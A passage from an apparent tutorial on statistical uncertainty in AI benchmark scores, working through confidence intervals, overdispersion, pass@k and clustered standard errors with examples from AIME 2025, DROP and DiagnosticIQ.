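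Someone who wants to use the score for another purpose has to show that the questions in that use are similar. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark as a distribution of difficulties, which can differ from the distribution in the intended use or miss some levels of difficulty. In the mixed model, the system with $\theta = 1$ had a generalized accuracy of 67%, but it would score 50% if every question were one unit harder on the log-odds scale. A standard error computed from the original questions does not account for this kind of shift.

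Real-world tasks can differ from benchmark questions in more than difficulty. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that a high score means little unless the benchmark predicts performance on related real-world tasks, and that benchmarks rarely do. GPQA Diamond is an exam, and in the survey by Bean and colleagues, fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. An evaluator can therefore treat the interval for generalized accuracy as the minimum uncertainty. If two systems are indistinguishable even assuming random sampling, moving to less similar tasks gives no reason to be more confident that they differ.

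A second set of 198 questions, written and filtered by the same kind of experts, would test the narrower claim about questions from the same process. For a system like the one in the uniform example, with ten answers per question, the scores on the two sets should differ by less than about 6 points in 95% of cases. A larger drop on the new set would suggest that the writing process had changed or that the system had seen the old questions in training.

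## AIME 2025: an average over thirty problems

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for high-school students, with two versions each year. According to Vals AI's *AIME*, entrants come from the top 5% on a qualifying exam, and the median entrant has historically solved four to six of the fifteen problems. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, describes the AIME 2025 benchmark as the two versions from February 2025 combined, thirty problems in all. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it by exact match and a random guess is almost never right.

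Each problem is worth 3.3 points of the benchmark score, compared with 0.5 points for a question in GPQA Diamond and 0.03 for one in BoolQ's development set. Evaluators therefore often run a system on the problems several times and average the results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) lists scores of 100% for GPT-5.2 and 94.0% for GPT-5.1, both without tools. Since 94.0% of thirty problems is 28.2, the GPT-5.1 score must be an average over several attempts. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, a news report, reports 99% for GPT-5.2.

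Scores this high leave little room to measure further improvement. Vals AI archived its AIME benchmark in April 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 98.13% on the 2024 and 2025 problems combined. MathArena, a platform for testing language models on mathematics, has replaced AIME 2025 with the 2026 edition, on which GPT-5.5 scored 97%. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report on the platform, concludes that such contests no longer distinguish between frontier models, though they remain useful for smaller models and for testing new methods.

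### Where the usual interval breaks down

For a system that solves 24 of the 30 problems, the usual 95% interval, which relies on the central limit theorem, is

$$0.8 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{30}} = 0.8 \pm 0.143,$$

or 65.7% to 94.3%. That is wide but not unreasonable.

If the system solves all 30 problems, the standard error is $\sqrt{1 \times 0/30} = 0$ and the interval contains only 100%, but a system with a true success rate of 95% has a 21% chance of a perfect score. With 27, 28 or 29 correct answers, the interval extends above 100%.

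One problem is that scores near the top have a lopsided distribution. A system with a 95% success rate can beat its expected score by at most 5 points, but it can fall short by much more. The formula also estimates the standard error from the score, so a lucky run raises the score and shortens the error bar.

For thirty independent problems, the exact coverage is the total probability of the scores whose intervals contain the true rate. The table compares the usual interval with the Wilson interval, which is explained below.

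| True success rate | Coverage of the usual 95% interval | Coverage of the Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94.6% | 96.4% |
| 90% | 80.9% | 97.4% |
| 95% | 78.2% | 93.9% |
| 99% | 26.0% | 96.4% |

Thirty problems are enough for the usual confidence interval if a system's true success rate is 80%, but far too few if it is 99%. The best systems score near the top of the scale.

### Wilson and Beta intervals

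Edwin Wilson published a better interval in 1927. The usual method computes one standard error from the observed score $\bar{x}$. Wilson's method instead tries every possible true rate $p$ with the standard error that $p$ itself implies, and keeps those that satisfy

$$|\bar{x} - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in $p$, and its two boundary values are the ends of the interval:

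$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(\bar{x} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm \frac{z}{2n}\sqrt{4n\,\bar{x}(1-\bar{x}) + z^2}\right).$$

For 24 of 30, the centre is 76.6% and the interval runs from 62.7% to 90.5%. The centre is the score the system would have after $z^2 \approx 3.84$ extra answers, half of them right. For 30 of 30, the upper end is 100% and the lower end simplifies to

$$\frac{n}{n+z^2} = \frac{30}{33.84} \approx 88.6\%.$$

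A Bayesian method reaches nearly the same result by another route. It starts from a prior distribution for the true rate, which describes what the evaluator believes before seeing any answers, and updates it with the results. If the prior is uniform, so that all rates from 0 to 1 are equally plausible, and the system gives $S$ right answers, the updated or "posterior" distribution is

$$p \mid S \;\sim\; \text{Beta}(1+S,\; 1+n-S).$$

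The Beta distribution is a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. Its density here is proportional to $p^S(1-p)^{n-S}$, the probability of the observed answers. For 24 correct answers out of 30, the posterior is Beta(25, 7). Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves an interval from 62.5% to 90.4%.

For a score of 30 out of 30, the posterior probability that the rate is below $x$ is $x^{31}$, and the 95% interval runs from 88.8% to 99.9%. It excludes 100% only because it leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end. An evaluator can instead use the 95% of the posterior where the density is highest, which runs from 90.8% to 100%.

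Wilson's method is designed to produce intervals that contain the true rate in 95% of repeated evaluations, while the Bayesian interval has a 95% probability of containing it, given the prior. The Clopper–Pearson interval, known as an "exact" method, contains the true rate in at least 95% of repeated evaluations. This guarantee makes the interval wider, from 61.4% to 92.3% for 24 of 30.

### Simulations with 3 to 100 questions

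Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated benchmarks. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of independent answers at each benchmark size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%.

With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation for the same design gives about 50% with 3 questions, 77% with 10 and 87% with 30. Much of the shortfall comes from benchmarks where the answers are all right or all wrong, because the interval then has zero width. When true rates are uniformly distributed, every number of right answers from 0 to $n$ is equally likely, so this happens in $2/(n+1)$ of the simulated benchmarks, which is half of them with 3 questions and 6.5% with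 30.

Bootstrap intervals, which also have zero width after a perfect run, did poorly too. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended coverage at every size.

The simulation's design partly guaranteed this for the Bayesian interval, because the true rates were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with rates concentrated around one half, at the high end and at the low end. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples, but the excess width shrank fairly quickly as the number of questions grew. Tests with fixed rates of 50%, 80% and 95% gave much the same results.

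The failures also occur in real evaluations. One test of tool use has 20 questions in which a language model must type strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter. Some of the usual intervals for this test had zero width, and others extended beyond the possible range. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults again when they calculated intervals from each model's first attempt at the fifteen problems of the second AIME 2025 exam.

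### Where Miller and his critics agree

Miller seems to advise the opposite. *A Statistical Approach to LLM Evaluation* summarizes the first of his five recommendations as using the central limit theorem to estimate a system's average over all possible questions, not only those in the benchmark.

The disagreement is mostly about small benchmarks, since Bowyer and colleagues accept the theorem for large ones. They don't name a minimum number of questions because it would depend on the context. They recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval as a default, since either is as easy to compute as the usual one. Switching makes little difference on a large benchmark. For a score of 80% on BoolQ's 3,270 development questions, each end of the Wilson interval is within 0.04 percentage points of the usual one.

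Both sides also agree that evaluators should report error bars and use a paired comparison when they test two systems on the same questions. Neither the theorem nor the Wilson formula corrects for answers that aren't independent.

The intervals also don't account for problems that a system has already seen. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) found eight of the thirty AIME 2025 problems online in similar form. They judged that these problems, which were mostly easier ones, did not affect the overall results.

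### Repeated attempts and overdispersion

Balunovic and colleagues had each model attempt every problem four times, and computed error bars by treating each model's 120 answers as independent trials. GPT-5 averaged 95.0%, plus or minus 3.9 points, and the top 1% of human participants scored 84.4%.

As with GPQA Diamond, the right width for the interval depends on which accuracy is being estimated. For GPT-5's accuracy on these thirty problems, plus or minus 3.9 points is, if anything, too wide. For its accuracy on similar problems, that width is correct only if GPT-5 had the same 95% chance on every problem. If all four attempts at a problem always ended the same way, they would give no more information than one attempt, and the interval for similar problems would be plus or minus 7.8 points.

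Results that cluster in this way are overdispersed, meaning that they vary more than independent right-or-wrong answers with one fixed success rate would. The Beta-Binomial model describes this. In the simple version used by Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, one system has a different success rate on each problem. These rates follow a Beta distribution, and the number of successes in $K$ attempts at a problem is binomial, given that problem's rate. If the rates have mean $m$ and their distribution is Beta$(\kappa m,\ \kappa(1-m))$, the number of successes $Y$ has variance

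$$\text{Var}(Y) = K\,m(1-m)\left[1 + \frac{K-1}{\kappa+1}\right].$$

The part before the bracket is the ordinary binomial variance. The concentration parameter $\kappa$ controls how closely the rates gather around their mean. When $\kappa$ is very large, the bracket is close to 1 and the model is nearly binomial. When $\kappa$ is close to 0, nearly every problem has a rate close to 0 or 1.

When $m = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 2$, the rates are uniform between 0 and 1, so in four attempts at a problem the system has a 20% chance of each number of successes from 0 to 4. Under the binomial model, it would have a 37.5% chance of exactly two successes and a 6.25% chance of four. The bracket equals 2, so four attempts at a problem give the same precision in estimating the mean rate as two independent attempts. Eighty attempts at a problem would give less precision than three independent ones.

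Buran and Čadek combine this idea with a Rasch model, the simplest item response model. As in the model for GPQA Diamond, the chance $p_{ij}$ that system $j$ solves problem $i$ depends on the system's ability and the problem's difficulty. In standard notation, the number of successes is

$$Y_{ij} \sim \text{BetaBinomial}\big(K,\ \kappa p_{ij},\ \kappa(1-p_{ij})\big).$$

The model already includes each problem's difficulty, so $\kappa$ captures only the variation that ability and difficulty don't explain. For instance, a system might know a trick for one hard geometry problem and solve it every time, even though a system of its ability would usually fail. A fault in the software around the system could also make attempts fail together, which seems more likely in long tasks with tools.

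Buran and Čadek fitted the model to results on AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark where scores are much lower (OpenAI reports 46.3% for GPT-5.2). Allowing for overdispersion markedly improved the fit on both. The ranking of systems hardly changed (the correlation was at least 0.995), but standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty.

The two findings are compatible. If every system attempts every problem equally often, a system's total number of successes largely determines its rank, whether or not those successes cluster. But clustering reduces the independent evidence behind each total, so a gap between two neighbouring systems is less conclusive than it looks. Even with a correlation of 0.995, a few neighbouring systems can swap ranks.

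*HoF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on finding known software vulnerabilities, measures this kind of improvement by comparing statistical models on expected log predictive density, a measure of how well a model predicts data not used to fit it. The Beta-Binomial version of the Rasch model scored 155 units higher than the binomial version, with a standard error of 21. Letting vulnerabilities also differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones brought no further gain.

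### Pass@k answers a different question

With several attempts per problem, evaluators can report something other than the average. The most common choice is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Its strict counterpart, written pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If $p$ is the system's success rate on a randomly chosen problem and attempts at the same problem are independent given $p$,

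$$\text{pass@}k = E\left[1-(1-p)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = E\left[p^k\right].$$

Both equal the average when $k = 1$. For larger $k$, they depend on how the success rates are spread over the problems, as these three systems with the same average show.

| Success rates across problems | Average | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every problem | 50% | 93.8% | 6.3% |
| Uniform from 0 to 100% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
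| 100% on half, 0% on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A high pass@k is valuable when something, such as a proof checker, can pick out the successful attempt. A student who asks for the answer to an AIME problem has no such checker, so four different answers are not much use even if one is right. The average is more relevant to that student, or pass^k if the system has to be dependable.

Epoch AI gives an example from harder contest problems. GPT-5 solved each one at least once in four tries, so its pass@4 was 100%, but its accuracy was above 67% and well short of perfect because it didn't solve them reliably. Similarly, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that developers can target the tasks an AI agent always fails, but can't do this when the failures change from run to run.

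Estimating pass@k takes some care. If $c$ of $K$ attempts at a problem succeed, the unbiased estimate is

$$1 - \binom{K-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{K}{k},$$

the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain a success. With two successes in eight attempts, pass@4 is $1 - 15/70 \approx 79\%$. Putting the observed rate of 25% into the formula $1-(1-p)^4$ gives only 68%, and such estimates are too low on average. The unbiased estimate needs at least $k$ attempts at each problem. When $K$ is exactly $k$, one success counts as much as $k$ successes, so much of the information in the attempts is lost.

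### A Bayesian alternative

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the average success rate. They place a separate uniform prior on the rate for each problem, which leads to a posterior mean of $(c_i+1)/(K+2)$ for a problem with $c_i$ successes. Averaging over the $n$ problems gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i+1}{K+2} = \frac{K\bar{x}+1}{K+2}.$$

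This rises steadily with the ordinary average $\bar{x}$, so if all systems have the same number of attempts, the Bayesian estimate ranks them exactly as average accuracy does. Its advantage is a measure of uncertainty that doesn't rely on the central limit theorem or shrink to zero after a perfect run. The method also extends to partial credit by replacing the Beta distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, its counterpart for more than two outcomes.

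As an estimate of accuracy, however, the number can be misleading. With four attempts, GPT-5's 95.0% becomes 80.0%. Under the uniform prior, a success rate of 10% is as plausible as one of 99%, which poorly describes how a frontier model performs on these problems. With 80 attempts the estimate would be 93.9%, because the prior would then have little effect.

Hariri and colleagues had each model attempt every problem 80 times and measured how many attempts it took for the ranking to settle, meaning that it matched the final ranking and stopped changing. For eleven models on HMMT, another high-school contest, this took about 44 attempts on average with the Bayesian estimate and about 70 with the best version of pass@k. On AIME 2025, the ranking often had not settled after 80 attempts. When they compared twenty models on AIME 2025 and gave those without a clear difference the same rank, there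 were only 11 distinct ranks.

The comparison puts pass@k at a disadvantage, because it was judged against a final ranking based on a different quantity, the average over all 80 attempts. If one system is steady and another erratic, pass@k may rank them differently from the average however many attempts there are. The results are good evidence that pass@k is a noisy substitute for the average, but an evaluator who wants to know the chance of at least one success still has to estimate pass@k.

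This method's uncertainty also covers only repeated attempts at the same thirty problems. Tironi and colleagues allow for the choice of problems by estimating the distribution of success rates from the data, with a mixture of up to four Beta distributions. From five attempts per problem, they predicted how systems would do over 60 attempts. On two collections of competition mathematics, their predictions of pass^60 and of the average of pass@1 to pass@60 were off by about 5 and 7 points. Using the observed rates directly gave errors of about 13 and 15 points. They still recommend the direct, unbiased estimates once there are at least $k$ attempts per problem.

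On AIME 2025, their 95% intervals contained the value from 80 attempts for all twenty models they tested. This is a lenient check, because the 80 attempts used the same thirty problems, while the intervals also allow for a different set of problems. The intervals were 25 to 30 points wide, about as wide as the Wilson interval for a single run with 24 right answers.

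## DROP: averaging questions that come in groups

Repeated attempts at one AIME problem tend to succeed or fail together, and the same can happen with different questions about one passage. DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs) is a reading benchmark whose 9,622 test questions cover only 588 passages, an average of 16.4 per passage.

To build DROP, Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) looked for Wikipedia passages containing many numbers, and found history articles and summaries of American football games especially suitable. They showed crowd workers five passages at a time and asked for at least twelve questions on any of them. Workers could submit only questions that an existing system, BiDAF, got wrong. For example, one passage lists the field goals in a game between Denver and Carolina, and one question is which kicker made the most. As in ReCoRD, each item score is an F1 score for word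 overlap with the correct answer, but in DROP it is 0 whenever the numbers don't match.

A system that credits one of those field goals to the wrong player will probably also fail a question about that player's longest kick. All the questions on a passage are harder if the passage is confusing and easier if the system read about the game in training. One worker may also have written several of the questions in much the same way. The scores can therefore be related even though Dua and colleagues call the questions "independent", by which they mean that no question refers back to an earlier one, as it might in a conversation.

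### Clustered standard errors

The usual standard error, $s/\sqrt{n}$, treats the 9,622 scores as separate pieces of evidence. Miller recommends a correction from the social sciences. Let $e_{i,c}$ be the score on question $i$ about passage $c$ minus the average of all $n$ scores. The clustered standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i<j} e_{i,c}\,e_{j,c}}\,.$$

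The first term under the root is the square of the usual standard error. The double sum covers each pair of questions $i$ and $j$ within each passage $c$ once. Each product is positive if both scores are on the same side of the average and negative if they are on opposite sides. When scores within a passage are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the usual standard error remains. When all scores within a passage are identical, each passage counts as a single observation. The formula still assumes that the passages are independent of one another.

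Apart from a negligible difference between $n$ and $n-1$, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i} e_{i,c}\Big)^2}.$$

The inner sum is a passage's total score minus the total it would have if each of its questions had the overall average score. Here are two imaginary systems that each answer twelve questions on four passages.

| | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 | Passage 4 | Usual SE | Clustered SE |
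|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| System B | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Both systems average two-thirds, so each passage should contribute two points. System B's passages differ from this by +1, +1, 0 and −2. The squares of these differences add up to 6, so the standard error is $\sqrt{6}/12 \approx 0.20$. System A's squares add up to only 2.

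As with the balanced and yes-prone systems on BoolQ, a histogram or a normality test can't show the difference, because both systems have eight ones and four zeros. If an evaluator shuffled all of a system's DROP scores among the passages, the histogram, the average and the usual standard error would stay the same, but the clustered standard error would fall to about the usual one.

### What 9,622 questions are worth

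Miller computed both standard errors from Anthropic models' results on three benchmarks. RACE-H has reading questions from school exams, and MGSM has 250 math problems, each given in ten languages. The last column below follows from his figures.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Usual SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 1,040 |
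| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 700 |

A standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, so the effective number of questions in DROP is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = 9622 \times \left(\frac{0.44}{1.34}\right)^2 \approx 1040.$$

The 95% interval around a DROP score is therefore about plus or minus 2.6 points instead of 0.9. RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP but is equivalent to nearly three times as many independent questions. With one question per passage, DROP would have 588 independent questions, so the other 9,034 add the equivalent of only about 450. The designers would need new passages to make the score more precise. Miller also warns that the published intervals for Llama 3 on reading benchmarks are probably too narrow, because they don't account for the grouping.

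A bootstrap can make the same correction if it resamples whole passages. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that does this, although the paper wrongly attributes Miller's threefold gap to repeated answers to the same question. The method also works for groups that evaluators create themselves. For *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote six paraphrases of most test questions and resampled each question together with all its paraphrases.

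### Two checks for grouped scores

The intra-cluster correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between groups. It is 0 if groups differ no more than chance would produce and 1 if all scores within each group are identical. Anglin explains how it leads to the design effect, a measure that the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. For groups of equal size $m$,

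$$\text{design effect} = \frac{\text{actual variance of the average}}{\text{variance if scores were independent}} = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective number of questions. Even a weak correlation matters in large groups. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which discusses safety tests whose prompts come from a few templates, gives examples with $\rho = 0.1$, where groups of 10 have a design effect of 1.9 and groups of 25 have one of 3.4.

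Working backwards from Miller's ratios gives a $\rho$ of about 0.09 for RACE-H, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.54 for DROP. DROP's value is surprisingly high because it suggests that different questions on a passage are more alike than MGSM's translations of the same problem. Part of the reason may be that DROP's passages have different numbers of questions. This raises the clustered standard error, which leads to a higher estimate of $\rho$ when the formula assumes equal groups.

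The other check needs only the accuracy in each group. If every question had the same success rate $p$ and all answers were independent, the accuracies of groups of $m$ questions would have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

This is the binomial spread. If the observed spread is much larger, the scores are grouped, and the square of the observed spread divided by the binomial spread estimates the design effect. For scores with partial credit, such as DROP's, the evaluator replaces $p(1-p)$ with the variance of the item scores.

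### DiagnosticIQ: thousands of questions from 118 rules

De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, ran this second check on their own benchmark. It has 6,690 multiple-choice questions about maintaining industrial equipment such as chillers and boilers. A program generated them from 118 expert-written rules, each linking sensor readings to the faults or repairs a technician should consider. If a rule requires condition 3 and either condition 1 or condition 2, the program writes separate questions for conditions 1 and 3 and for conditions 2 and 3. It also varies the right and wrong options. The analysis covers the 5,180 questions that ask for the most relevant action, about 44 per rule.

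For a system with 75% accuracy and 45 questions per rule, the binomial spread is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25/45} \approx 0.065$, which De Silva and colleagues round to 0.07. The observed standard deviation of accuracy across rules averaged 0.222 over the models they tested. The squared ratio of the observed to the binomial spread is about 12, so the 5,180 questions are equivalent to roughly 440 independent ones. De Silva and colleagues also computed intervals directly from the accuracies for each rule. These intervals were 3.2 times as wide as the usual ones, which implies about 500 independent questions.

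They report a much smaller effective number, about 130, based on an intra-cluster correlation of $\rho = 0.896$. That correlation is incompatible with their standard deviation across rules of 0.222, which implies a $\rho$ of about 0.25. With $\rho = 0.896$, the standard deviation would be about 0.41. A value near 0.9 would be plausible for the reliability of a rule's average over 44 questions, and they may have mistakenly calculated that instead.

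De Silva and colleagues offer weak evidence that the accuracies are strongly bimodal, with models getting some rules almost always right and others almost always wrong. Sarle's bimodality coefficient, defined in the exam section, averages 0.439 across models, below the usual threshold of 0.555. They say that two models exceed the threshold, but of the two coefficients they list, Gemini 3.1 Pro's is above it at 0.586 and Qwen3.6-35B's is below it at 0.547. More rules have accuracies near the middle of the scale than near the ends. On average, 31.2% are between 40% and 60%, while 18.8% are at most 10% or at least 90%, and both ranges cover a fifth of the scale.

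The wide spread across rules still matters when interpreting a score of 75%. Subtracting the binomial variation leaves a standard deviation of about 0.21, so accuracies of 54% on one rule and 96% on another would be unremarkable. A technician who keeps seeing the same fault will get the model's accuracy on that rule, which could be far from 75%. The average is also less precise than it would be if the questions were independent. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 75.9% when each rule counted equally, with an interval from 72.0% to 79.7%. Its lead over the second-placed model had a p-value of 0.15 in a test that treated questions as independent and 0.51 in one that compared the models rule by rule.

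De Silva and colleagues suspect that models recognize the shape of a rule without evaluating its conditions. They found that the typical model scored at least 90% on 10.2 times as many rules as it would if all rules were equally difficult. But ordinary differences in difficulty could also produce this result. They got better evidence from a separate experiment, in which they reversed the comparison signs in the conditions, so that "above" became "below", and added the option "None of the above". Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the original answer 63% of the time.

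### Looking for groups without labels

DROP and DiagnosticIQ include the source of each question. In other benchmarks, evaluators have to look for related questions themselves. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft made an early attempt at this in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*. They studied four benchmarks, ANLI (judging whether one statement follows from another), HellaSwag (predicting how a description continues), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CNN/Daily Mail (summarizing news stories).

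For each benchmark they made a table with a row for every prompt and a column for each of 8 to 14 models. They counted two prompts as similar if the same models did well on both. To see whether the similarities could be due to chance, they shuffled the scores within each column many times, which preserves every model's average but breaks any link between prompts. On the three benchmarks with right-or-wrong scores, the distribution of similarities differed from that of the shuffled tables, with p-values of 0.00002.

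Other results depended on the similarity measure. For the average similarity on ANLI, the p-value was 0.0009 with Jaccard similarity and 0.60 with Hamming similarity, which is the share of models that score the same on both prompts. The Hamming p-value is uninformative because the average Hamming similarity over all pairs of prompts depends only on how many right answers each model has, which shuffling cannot change.

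A more serious limitation is that shuffling also removes differences in difficulty. If some prompts are hard for every model, their rows will resemble one another even if the prompts have nothing else in common. The test therefore shows that the scores have some structure, but not that the prompts form groups like DROP's passages.

Ailem and colleagues then reweighted the prompts. They grouped prompts with similar results into clusters and either kept one representative per cluster or weighted each prompt by its distance from the representative. Some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking. With 100,000 sets of random weights, scores changed by up to 10% on the three right-or-wrong benchmarks, and the top two models on ANLI swapped places about half the time.

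Ordinary sampling error explains most of the changes under random weights, because drawing weights this way is a form of bootstrap. For 1,200 unrelated prompts and a score of 80%, the most extreme of 100,000 draws would be about 5 points above or below the original score. The two leading models on ANLI were also nearly tied.

Similar wording explained the related results only on CNN/Daily Mail, where models did about equally well on stories on the same topic, such as the economy. On ANLI, human annotators' notes on why they thought a model had failed helped explain the related results. Several of these notes mentioned arithmetic, and grouping questions by topic could miss a cluster of questions that share this kind of difficulty.

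### Later evidence on related questions

Later studies confirm that benchmark questions overlap, but disagree about how much this matters. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) represented prompts as lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, found signs of clustering in every benchmark it examined, and proposed a Bayesian model that uses these clusters. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) found considerable overlap in many benchmarks, both in the text of the questions and in how models rank on them.

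*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports more reassuring results. After an item response model accounted for the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties, the remaining correlations between questions averaged 0.004 on HellaSwag and 0.002 on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. About 1% of HellaSwag question pairs had correlations above 0.20, probably because of shared templates or topics.

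The average correlation between questions can be tiny even when the design effect is large. Only about 1 in 600 pairs of DROP questions share a passage. If all other pairs are unrelated, DROP's design effect of 9.3 corresponds to an average correlation of less than 0.001 over all pairs. The residual correlations in the item response study are calculated across models, so they don't convert directly into a design effect for one model's score. Even so, examining the pairs most likely to be related would be safer than relying on the average over all pairs.

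The choice of groups can also affect whether a benchmark can detect a difference between two systems. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. A gap counted as resolved if the benchmark had enough questions to detect a difference that large 80% of the time. Treating questions as independent left four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models unresolved, while grouping them by subject left six unresolved.

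Whether subjects should count as groups depends on what conclusion someone wants to draw. *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, cites the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues, who argue that the need for clustering depends on how the data were sampled, not on correlation alone. DROP's designers selected passages and then collected questions on each, so passages are the natural groups. MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects are groups only if the conclusion extends to other subjects. If it covers only those 14, the choice of subjects adds no uncertainty.

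### When there are too few groups

Fourteen groups are also too few for the clustered formula to be reliable. *GYROval* cites the economists Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller (not the Miller who studied DROP), who found that clustered standard errors are too small when there are few groups. It gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum.

The formula measures deviations from the observed average, which is computed from the same groups. With a single passage, the deviations always add up to zero, so the standard error is zero. With $T$ independent groups of equal size, the squared standard error is on average only $(T-1)/T$ of the true variance. The multiplier of 1.96 is also too small, because the standard error is a rough estimate. Economists commonly replace 1.96 with a value from the t-distribution, which is 2.78 for five groups. Both corrections together make the interval about 1.6 times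 as wide for five groups, but only 4% wider for 50.

Bowyer and colleagues found the same weakness in simulated benchmarks. They drew an overall success rate $\theta$ for a system, then a rate near $\theta$ for each group of questions, and then the right and wrong answers. In small benchmarks, intervals based on the clustered standard error contained $\theta$ less often than they should. The Wilson interval, which worked well for independent questions, also failed because it doesn't account for the groups.

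Their remedy is a Bayesian model in which the number of right answers in group $c$, with $m_c$ questions, is

$$Y_c \sim \text{BetaBinomial}\big(m_c,\ d\theta,\ d(1-\theta)\big).$$

This is the distribution that described repeated attempts on AIME, with $d$ in place of $\kappa$. A small $d$ means success rates differ widely between groups. To fit the model, the evaluator draws many pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from their prior distributions and weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed results. The evaluator then resamples the pairs by weight and cuts off 2.5% of the $\theta$ values at each end to get a 95% interval. Unlike the clustered formula, this method works when a system gets every question right.

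Of the methods they compared, only this one had the right coverage at all benchmark sizes, but the simulated data matched the method's priors, as in their test with independent questions. When the data didn't match the priors, its coverage was generally no worse than that of intervals based on the central limit theorem, and often better. The model is for right-or-wrong answers, so DROP's F1 scores would need a different distribution.

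### Averaging by question or by group

Clustered standard errors change the error bar but not the score. When groups differ in size, such as one passage with eight questions and another with two, we must also decide whether each question or each group should count equally.

| | Passage 1 (8 questions) | Passage 2 (2 questions) | Average by question | Average by passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 7 right (87.5%) | 0 right (0%) | 70% | 43.75% |
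| System D | 4 right (50%) | 2 right (100%) | 60% | 75% |

System C leads if every question counts equally, and system D leads if every passage does. Both averages are valid. Averaging by question estimates success on a randomly chosen question, and averaging by passage estimates it on a randomly chosen passage.

The choice should depend on why some groups are larger. DROP's crowd workers could spread their twelve questions over five passages as they liked, so a passage may have many questions only because they were easy to write. Averaging by passage removes that influence. In DiagnosticIQ, air handling units account for 58% of the questions. De Silva and colleagues kept this imbalance on purpose because these units are the most common equipment at most sites and offer the largest energy savings. These reasons support weighting them heavily for a typical site. Weighting each rule by its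 number of questions is harder to defend, because that number partly reflects how many alternative conditions the rule contains.

The ranking changes in DiagnosticIQ too, though only slightly. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5.4 by 76.6% to 75.3% when every question counts equally, but GPT-5.4 leads by 72.1% to 70.8% when each of the 16 types of equipment counts equally. De Silva and colleagues recommend averaging the questions within each rule, then the rules within each type of equipment, and finally the types. GPT-5.4 also leads on this measure, but no two of the four leading models differ significantly when the rules are the unit of analysis.

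When groups are independent and count equally, the evaluator can find the standard error by computing one average per group and applying $s/\sqrt{T}$ to the $T$ group averages. If all groups are the same size, as in MGSM with its ten languages per problem, both ways of averaging give the same score.

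## Atari games: averages dominated by a few extreme scores

Item scores on DROP lie between 0 and 1, so no single question can move the average far. Games for the Atari 2600 console have no such ceiling. Researchers use them to test reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from the points it wins. Each game is an item, but raw points are not comparable between games. The usual human reference is 30 points in Breakout and 69,571 in Private Eye. Evaluators therefore rescale every score:

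$$x = \frac{\text{system's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}.$$

Random play gets 0 and the human reference gets 1, but a system can score far above 1.

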